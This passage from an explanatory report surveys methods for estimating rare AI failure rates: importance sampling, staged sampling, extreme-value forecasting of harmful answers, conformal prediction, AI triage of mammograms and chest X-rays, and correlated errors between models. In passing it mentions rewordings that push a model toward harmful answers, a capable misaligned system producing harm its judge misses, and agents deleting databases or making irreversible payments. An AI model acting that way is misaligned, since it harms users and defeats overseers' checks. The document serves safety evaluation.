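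Reichherzer and colleagues show that the slope can be estimated from answers at one alteration strength, without counting failures at several strengths and fitting a line. For each failing answer, they use the token probabilities that the models have already produced to calculate how fast the answer's probability rises as the alteration gets stronger. The slope is the average of these rates over the failing answers. In the secret-token example, they estimated both the starting rate and the slope from 1,024 answers by one altered model, 124 of which were failures.

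Thirty-seven of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting. The lowest rate was about one in 100,000. Twenty-nine of the estimates were for single expressions, such as the secret-token comparison, and 12 were for whole functions from a security benchmark.

The functions are the more informative test because they can fail in several ways. In one case, the altered model's failures included none of the failing programs that the real model wrote. Importance sampling then gave estimates 60 to 80 times too low, much like the second kind of failure in the example above, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. When the altered model did reproduce the real failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

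Extrapolation does better in the difficult cases because it requires only the trend in the observed failures, but it assumes the trend holds all the way back to the real model. That assumption failed badly in two of the 12 function cases, where one estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high. A tester with no direct count could not have known which estimates to trust. Comparing the two methods' results helps somewhat, since a large gap is a reason to collect more data.

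### Searching in stages

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and samples more heavily from answers that seem to be heading toward a failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at several points, sort the unfinished answers into groups, and make more copies of those in the groups that seem more likely to fail. Each copy gets a smaller weight, so the group's total weight stays the same.

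Suppose testers begin 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look risky after ten words. The testers replace those ten, whose total weight is 0.01, with 500 copies that each have a weight of 0.00002. They also keep 500 of the ordinary answers, which share the remaining weight of 0.99. The model then finishes all 1,000 answers. If 50 of the risky copies end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or one in 1,000.

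Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a related method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If there are six thresholds, and one in ten of the cases that reach each threshold passes it, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability with 1,000 samples at each stage takes 6,000 samples instead of several million.

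Both methods need a signal that shows which cases are getting closer to failure. Liu and colleagues proved that their estimate is correct on average whatever signal they use, but a poor signal makes it less efficient than sampling directly and counting failures. They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 stories. The best signals, which came partly from the model's internal state, made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When they grouped the unfinished stories at random, it was less than a fifth as efficient.

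Even with the best signal, estimates from individual runs varied by more than the rate being measured. The average of 40 runs was within 5% of the reference rate, but a tester who could do only one run could not rely on its estimate. Doubling the efficiency is also a small gain when the alternative requires a million answers.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) revise finished answers instead. They cut an answer at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result in a way that favors the rare property. They then use weights to correct for this preference. They used this method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found no examples.

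### When the input is the rare part

All of these methods except Parulekar and Liu's estimate how often a model fails on a given request. Research on rare inputs began earlier, with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They gave each model random strings of text and had it always choose its most probable next token, so that the output depended only on the input. They then tested methods for estimating how often the model would choose a particular token, using tokens it chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They ran each model on more than four billion inputs to measure the true rates, but each estimation method could use only about 65,000.

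Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how often a model produces a very rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and weights them by how likely they are to occur. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical distribution to them, and calculates how often they would reach the region where the model produces the token. In tests, importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than direct sampling.

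Wu and Hilton nonetheless think the second approach is worth pursuing, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input and return zero, but one could estimate the probability by treating the function's output as random. Any method that depends on finding an example would also miss a dangerous behavior with a similarly obscure trigger.

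Comparing such methods also requires a way to score their errors. Wu and Hilton's score depends on *r*, the true rate divided by the estimate:

penalty = *r* − ln *r* − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. But the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and search methods often return zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer would not know in practice.

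Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. On Wu and Hilton's test, Parulekar and Liu's staged method did best, or tied, when the two kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the best method was Wu and Hilton's main form of activation extrapolation, which tends to guess too high. Someone deciding whether an agent may act alone could reasonably prefer this method, since an overestimate may delay a useful system but an underestimate may release a dangerous one. The evaluator should choose the weighting before seeing the results, or a developer could pick whichever weighting favors the lowest estimate.

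### Forecasting from a test set to full use

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests but expect it to receive 100,000 or more in use, some of which will be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how risky the worst of them will be. It uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

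They start by estimating each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. This gives far more information than a pass or fail. A request with a one-in-8,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and one with a one-in-a-billion chance will both nearly always pass a single test, but the first is much more worrying.

They then look at the riskiest requests. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, the theory suggests, under fairly general conditions, that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The following example uses invented numbers, with a factor of 3/4:

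| Riskiest request in | −ln *Q* | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few requests it depends on. If −ln *Q* for the riskiest request in 1,000 were 10 instead of 9, the factor would be 5/6, and the final forecast would be about one in 1,000 instead of one in 160. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten riskiest test requests, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it.

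The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When results from 900 requests were used to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones.

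Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the requests. That chance can be high even when no single request is risky. The errors in these forecasts were somewhat smaller than in those for the worst request.

Most of these results concern the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability that it would produce any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

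The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as those in use. That mix can change as attackers learn what works and users find new uses for a model. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect the risk. They had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. A test set with only the original wording would have missed nearly all of that risk. When they included the rewordings and used 30% of the requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, the predictions were close.

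### The need for a named failure and an accurate judge

Each of these methods estimates the rate of a failure that somebody has already described. Even if every estimate is low, a failure that nobody has described could still be common. For example, testers looking for collisions would not have discovered that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses, however accurately they estimated the collision rate.

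Staged sampling gives the most accurate estimates when the definition of failure changes after the samples are drawn. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text, which made toxic text more than six times as common, and then reused their old samples to estimate the new rate. Most versions of staged sampling gave average estimates within about 2% of that rate, while importance sampling aimed at the old definition was nearly 60% too low. Reusing samples this way helps only after somebody has noticed that the definition was too narrow.

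The judge's false alarms also limit the estimate, because they make up a larger share of flagged answers as failures get rarer. If a model fails once in a million answers, the judge can wrongly flag no more than one good answer in ten million if false alarms are to stay at about a tenth of the true failures. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 million good answers without a false alarm, so testing the judge would be harder than the original problem of estimating the model's failure rate.

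Importance sampling does not remove this limit, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the real model's answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, the 900 good ones have an average weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flagged one of them, the estimate would rise from one in a million to about one in 900.

But with only about 100 flagged answers, people can check them all, starting with those that have the largest weights. Importance sampling is therefore much more practical than a direct count with the same judge, which might require people to check thousands of false alarms. Rechecking flagged answers cannot recover the failures that the judge misses. If the judge misses half of the failures of every kind, the error may be tolerable when the estimate is already uncertain by a factor of three. But if it never recognizes one kind of failure, the estimate omits that kind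 entirely. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

The result for Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in 7,400 harmless answers, spread evenly across requests, 74% of the requests would have had at least one flagged answer even if the model had never given a harmful one. Results for the other models make false alarms an unlikely explanation. Only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000. The judge might still have made more mistakes on Llama's answers, and people could largely settle the question by reading flagged answers to the 232 requests involved.

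Many of the methods also require access that only a developer has. Angell and colleagues use the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and Reichherzer and colleagues use the full token probabilities from two versions of a model. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually has neither. The customer could still sample answers and forecast from them, which would cost more, or ask the developer to run the estimate and share the results. Either way, the estimate is reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

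### Large models and long tasks

The rarest events that researchers have checked come from the smallest models and the simplest failures:

| Research | Largest model tested | What counted as a failure | Rarest rate checked against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Four layers | One particular next token | About 1 in a billion |
| Yang and colleagues | 2.6 billion parameters | Mostly, chosen tokens in outputs of up to 50 tokens | About 1 in a billion |
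| Reichherzer and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Insecure code in short programs | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Harmful answers to single requests | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Harmful answers to single requests | About 1 in 400 |

Liu and colleagues also reached about one in 80,000, but only on the small story-writing model. Only Jones and colleagues used larger models, the commercial Claude models, but they forecast over a range of at most a thousandfold. They argue that going from there to billions of requests takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That may be true, but checking it by direct counting would be too expensive.

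None of these experiments involved an agent carrying out a long task, although Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases or make irreversible payments as motivation for their research. Long outputs are a problem for importance sampling because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If each token of a failing output is 5% more likely under the real model than under the altered one, the weight of a 50-token output is 1.05^50, or about 11. For 1,000 tokens, it is more than 10^21. A sample would almost never include such an output, and if it did, that one output would determine the whole estimate.

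Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by adding a model of how the user responds and multiplying the ratios over all the turns. Extending it to agents would also require a realistic simulation of the files, websites and people an agent deals with, and the estimate would leave out any failure the simulation can't produce.

The company with 100,000 agents could tolerate about 2.7 failures in 100 million actions, provided its safeguards stopped all but one in 1,000 failures from doing serious harm. That rate is several hundred times lower than the lowest rate Reichherzer and colleagues checked. If each agent's 1,000 daily actions made up one task, the limit would be about 2.7 failures in 100,000 tasks, which is within the range they measured. But they measured failure rates on programs a few lines long, and the company would have to estimate the rate for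 a full day's work.

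## Having the system hand back cases it may get wrong

If a system fails too often to act alone on every case, a company may still be able to let it act alone on most of them. Under selective prediction, the system gives each output a confidence score, acts if the score passes a threshold, and hands the other cases to a person. This removes errors only if wrong outputs tend to get low scores. It has worked well in tests on hundreds of thousands of mammograms, but language models' stated confidence is a much less reliable guide to their errors.

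### Choosing a threshold

Every case that a system hands back costs somebody time, so the threshold depends on what an error costs compared with a review. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best possible rule for pattern-recognition systems. In the form that *Odds Law* (2026) gives, the system should act if

chance of being right > 1 − (cost of handing back ÷ cost of an error)

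If a person can check a refund claim for $2 and a wrong refund costs $40, an agent should act when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If a wrong refund costs $40,000, it should act only above 99.995%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that this rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts. The error rate on accepted cases is the share of those cases it gets wrong. Each threshold produces one pair of these numbers, and plotting the pairs gives a risk–coverage curve.

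Suppose a system gets 2% of a million cases wrong. Its owner sets the threshold so that it hands back 10% of cases, and these contain 80% of the errors. People then read 100,000 cases to catch 16,000 errors. The system acts on the other 900,000 and gets 4,000 wrong, a rate of 0.44%. The table continues the example with invented figures for lower coverage:

| Coverage | Errors left | Error rate on accepted cases | Extra cases read per extra error caught |
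|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 2% | – |
| 90% | 4,000 | 0.44% | 6 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 0.25% | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.1% | 200 |

The system hands back the obvious errors first, so reviewers have to read more cases to find each further error. With a perfect ranking, the system could hand back only its 20,000 errors and act on everything else. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real systems fall short of this ideal.

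A system may have to hand back many cases to reach a low error rate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, in which a classifier had to decline to label 40% of the photographs to reach a 2% error rate. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses.

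### Calibration and discrimination

Handing back cases below a confidence threshold screens out errors only if the system assigns lower confidence to its errors than to its successes. This property is called discrimination. Calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy, is not enough, because a system can be perfectly calibrated while stating the same confidence in every answer, and then no threshold can separate its errors from its successes.

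Calibration is not necessary either. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, and states 60% confidence when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but handing back every case below 55% confidence would remove every error.

Developers often correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores. If they halve every score, the order stays the same, so a system that hands back the lowest-scoring 10% of cases still hands back the same ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual corrections rarely change the order much, so they do little for selective prediction. Methods that use more information about each case, or combine several models, improved the ranking more. Some errors remain with any method, because even an ideal classifier would get some ambiguous cases wrong.

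Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with a ratio of costs. But an owner with enough labeled cases does not need calibrated scores. They can find the score above which errors are rare enough, then check that threshold on new labeled cases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set such a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any model and produces a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to three answers to a refund claim: approve, reject or investigate. The method has four steps:

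1. Collect *n* claims that have known correct answers and were not part of the model's training data. Here *n* is 999.
2. Score each claim as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If α is 5%, that is the 950th. Suppose it is 0.90.
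4. For a new claim, keep every answer whose score would be 0.90 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 10%.

If the model gives "approve" a probability of 93%, "reject" 5% and "investigate" 2%, only "approve" remains and the agent can act. If the probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%, both "approve" and "reject" remain and a person decides.

The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the new claim comes from the same source as the other 999, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set includes the correct answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces larger sets and hands back more claims.

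The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the system does badly on one group, though an owner might assume it covers each group. If 90% of claims are in English and their sets contain the correct answer 96% of the time, the sets for the other claims could contain it only 86% of the time and the average would still be 95%.

It also does not apply to the accepted cases alone. If 80% of claims get a single answer and all the misses (5% of all claims) fall among them, the agent will be wrong on 6.25% of the claims it decides. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) mentions related methods that use held-out cases to reach a chosen accuracy on accepted answers.

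The guarantee also requires the test cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. A new tax rule or a new type of customer breaks this condition. If 2% of claims are of a new kind and the model misses all of them, a guaranteed miss rate of 1% can rise to nearly 3%.

Guaranteeing a very low miss rate this way takes as much data as it does with any other method. To guarantee a miss rate of at most one in a million, the owner needs at least 999,999 labeled cases. With fewer, the method has to put every possible answer in every set, so the agent would hand back every case.

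Finally, the guarantee bounds errors without bounding harm, since a $40 mistake counts the same as a $40,000 one. Conformal risk control addresses this by replacing the miss rate with an average loss. The loss on each case must have a known maximum, *B*, and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. The owner picks the least cautious threshold for which

(*n* × average loss on the test cases + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

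If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is then no higher than the target. Suppose the target is $1 per claim, the payment system refuses refunds above $500, and the owner has 4,999 labeled claims. The method counts the next claim as a $500 loss, which adds ten cents to the average, so the average loss in the test can be about 90 cents. If there were no cap and a single error could cost $40,000, the owner would need 39,999 labeled claims even if the agent lost nothing on any of them. The method limits only the average loss, so an owner who cannot survive one large loss needs the cap even with that many labeled claims.

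### Unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score compares the answers a model can give, so it can be high for an input that fits none of them. A classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" has to divide 100% between them when given a photo of a truck, and it may give one of them 99%.

Engineers can add a detector that measures how unusual an input is, for example by its distance from the training examples in the model's internal representation. They can set the detector's threshold by the conformal method. If the detector hands back a new input only when that input is among the ten most unusual in a group with 999 familiar ones, it will hand back about 1% of familiar inputs by mistake. There is no similar guarantee for the share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch, because that depends on how they differ from the familiar ones. The system also has to respond to what it detects, which Waymo's car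 failed to do when it detected the water on the flooded road and drove on.

Distribution shift, a difference between testing conditions and conditions of use, can also weaken the ranking even when no single input looks strange. Rabanser and Papernot treat it as a separate source of error, which they say calls for changes in how developers train the model. Even routine differences in equipment can affect the ranking. In a Norwegian study of mammograms, the AI system scored a random exam with cancer above a random healthy exam 92.7% of the time on Siemens machines, but only 89.5% on GE machines.

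### Mammograms that AI could clear alone

That study is also the largest test of clearing mammograms without a radiologist. Most European screening programs have two radiologists read each exam, although fewer than one exam in 100 shows cancer. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a commercial system on just over a million exams from 2004 to 2021 and asked what would have happened if it had cleared the least suspicious ones. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers in these exams. Doctors diagnosed another 1,812, called interval cancers, after a screening that had not led to a cancer diagnosis.

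| Share cleared by AI | Radiologist-found cancers among them | Extra exams cleared per extra cancer missed | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | about 24,200 | 342 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | about 2,400 | 625 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | about 1,100 | 838 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | about 460 | 1,116 |

This is a risk–coverage curve from real data, and it steepens like the invented one. Clearing the first half of the exams would have missed one cancer for every 24,200 exams, while going from 80% to 90% would have missed one for every 460 additional exams.

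At 70%, about one cleared exam in 6,700 contained a cancer that radiologists had found. Including interval cancers, the rate was about one in 970. The lower rate is the right measure of what a program would lose by switching, since the radiologists had not caught the interval cancers either. In 12 of the 107, both radiologists had independently rated the exam as at least moderately suspicious, so not all of them were subtle.

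Hovda and colleagues worked with old exams. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a prospective trial that Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran with 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Two radiologists read every exam in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI alone. In parallel, an AI system labeled 19,917 exams (63.6%) as normal, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with its help.

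The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the usual strategy found 198. The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the usual one caught, including 11 in exams that the AI had cleared. Those 11 amount to about one missed cancer per 1,800 cleared exams, with a 95% upper bound of about one per 1,100 by the Poisson method. The true rate could be higher, because the trial could not count cancers that both strategies missed.

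*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the system's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares those 11 cancers with the 54 that only the AI strategy found. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favors the AI strategy. But the gain came from the exams that radiologists read with AI support. Having the AI clear the rest could only miss cancers. If radiologists had read those exams too, they might have found up to 11 more, but that would have taken nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. A program short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere.

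The trial also shows that an average can hide a group of cases where the system does worse. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-ray images from several angles. Based on the workload figures in Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, that is about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams, compared with one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few cases, but the difference would justify a separate threshold for tomosynthesis until there is more evidence.

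The AI strategy also led to more women being called back for further tests, 5.5% compared with 4.8% under usual practice. Allegretto writes that this met the trial's standard for being no worse than usual practice, while OncoDaily writes that it did not. OncoDaily's account fits the standard it reports, since the relative increase was 14.8% and the standard allowed only 5%.

The choice of system matters as much as the threshold. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied Mirai, an openly available model that predicts cancer risk over the next year, to 114,229 mammograms from one American center. Letting it clear about 69% of them would have missed 117 of the 716 cancers radiologists had caught, or 16%. The Norwegian figure was 1.8% at nearly the same coverage. The populations and definitions differ,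 and Bernstein and colleagues were demonstrating a method, not recommending a system. Still, the gap shows how much the share of missed cancers depends on how well a system distinguishes mammograms with cancer from those without.

They also estimated how much radiologists might make up for these losses by reading fewer exams and reading each more carefully. If radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they currently miss in the remaining exams, a program could clear 36% of its exams without missing more cancers overall. The 30% is hypothetical, so a program should measure the improvement before relying on it.

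### Chest X-rays, and checking the cleared cases

When real findings are rare, the error rate on accepted cases can be low even if the system misses many of them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI systems that sort chest X-rays. In an Indian study of more than a million X-rays, the AI cleared 99.8%, and only about one in 1,000 of those was abnormal. But it cleared a third of all abnormal X-rays. An owner therefore needs to know both the error rate on accepted cases and the share of all failures that get through.

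Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of 575,549 chest exams in Moscow. That denominator includes exams the AI did not clear. The AI cleared 54.8% of the exams, and the later review, by the same team, lists 290 missed findings. Dividing those by the cleared exams alone gives 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

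Once radiologists stop reading cleared images, nobody routinely discovers the misses. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that radiologists read a random sample of them. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 3,000 cleared exams and find no misses to show that fewer than one in 1,000 contains a missed finding. At the Spanish trial's rate, a sample of that size would contain at least one cancer about 80% of the time, so even a system within the limit would usually need a larger audit.

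The auditors should also not know that the AI has cleared an image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 45 cancers among 262,055 exams that the AI had tagged as normal in a German program where radiologists still read every exam. Radiologists found one cancer in about every 7,700 tagged exams when they used the AI, and one in about every 4,300 when they did not. The tag may have made them less careful, although the two groups of exams were not identical.

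Strong results alone do not make autonomous reading legal. Nash and colleagues explain that British rules require a human operator to sign each report, and ScreenPoint Medical says that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

### How well language models know when they are wrong

A mammography system answers the same question about every image, whereas a language model may face a different kind of task each time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A single correction, such as lowering every stated confidence by ten points, would therefore improve calibration on hard tasks but worsen it on the easiest ones.

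Research mathematics is an extreme test because nobody knows the answers in advance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After removing problems that someone had already solved or that were badly stated, they had 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%. (Nine new results in research mathematics are impressive in themselves.)

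The model's stated probabilities were less well calibrated than a constant 50% would have been, but they did somewhat separate the problems it solved from those it didn't. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only nine successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just over 50% to about 90%. The model also chose the problems itself, so the test provides no evidence about problems it would have rated below 50%.

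The model solved four of the 17 problems where it rated its chance of success at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the 17. But a 75% threshold would have been useless for deciding when the model could act alone, since 13 of the 17 attempts it would have let through failed. The failures did little harm here because a proof-checking program verified the results, but an agent that sends payments has no equivalent check.

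On some tasks, a confidence threshold would hand people the better answers and keep the worse ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age from a piece of writing. In five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. A threshold would have had this effect with the Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok models. This was one narrow task, but it means that an owner has to measure discrimination on the work the agent will do rather than assume it from results elsewhere.

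Even if a system is good at telling which cases it may get wrong, it may hand back more than people can review. The agents at the company with 100,000 of them take 100 million actions a day. If they handed back 1% of those, checking the resulting million actions at a minute each would take about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. If one action in 100 is hard to undo, and the agents handed back only 1% of the hard-to-undo actions, 21 reviewers would be enough. The company would then have to rely on other safeguards for all other actions.

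## Checking that failures are independent and will stay rare

Ten thousand test runs without a failure show that a system fails less than about 0.03% of the time, but only if the runs are independent and resemble the work the system will do. Both assumptions are often false for AI systems, but assessors can usually find out how badly a test violates them and can sometimes correct the result.

### Repeated tests

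A tester who needs 10,000 tests will probably write 100 templates, such as a customer asking for a refund on a late order, and fill in each one with 100 sets of names, dates and amounts. An agent that handles one version of a template correctly is likely to handle the others correctly too, so the later runs provide less information than the first.

Statisticians have the same problem when they survey several members of one household. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces their correction, the design effect, to Kish in 1965. If *n* runs fall into equal groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group, then

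effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Every run counts in full when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, all the runs in a group succeed or fail together, so each group counts as one run. With 100 runs per template and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 10,000 runs carry about as much information as 198 independent ones. The zero-failure bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%.

| Templates | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective runs (ρ = 0.5) | Zero-failure bound |
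|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Testers who keep rerunning the same 100 templates can never get past 200 effective runs. They gain far more by writing new templates.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the formula describes the variance of an average, so using its result in the zero-failure bound gives only a rough answer. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate and assumes that those rates follow a beta distribution. For the same 10,000 runs, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%. An assessor who trusts neither calculation can count only one run per template, which gives a bound of 3% whatever the correlation is.

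Correlations in real tests vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers, about 20 for each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set gave as much information as 407 independent answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated margins of error for Anthropic models with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for groups tripled the margin, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the margin grew by 10%.

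An assessor can also use Miller's comparison as a check, by grouping the results by template, calculating the margin of error with and without the grouping, and comparing the two. The check matters most when the record contains no failures, but it can't be done then because the results have no variation from which to calculate ρ. The assessor has to estimate ρ from an older version that did fail or from near misses, or assume the worst-case value.

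Outsiders often cannot work out how failures cluster. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude 2 328 harmful prompts and reported four bad results. The testers collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, but the report did not give the number of bad answers. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found none with the information needed to work out how results clustered.

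### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers sometimes have several people write the same program separately, hoping that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

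The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

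Some pairs were much worse than that average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

The students had not copied each other, but they had found the same parts of the problem hard. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

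The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that they are useless. Advocates of the method criticized the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

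### Shared errors between language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shared errors also affect any test that uses a model as the judge. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, since a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given too.

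Models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

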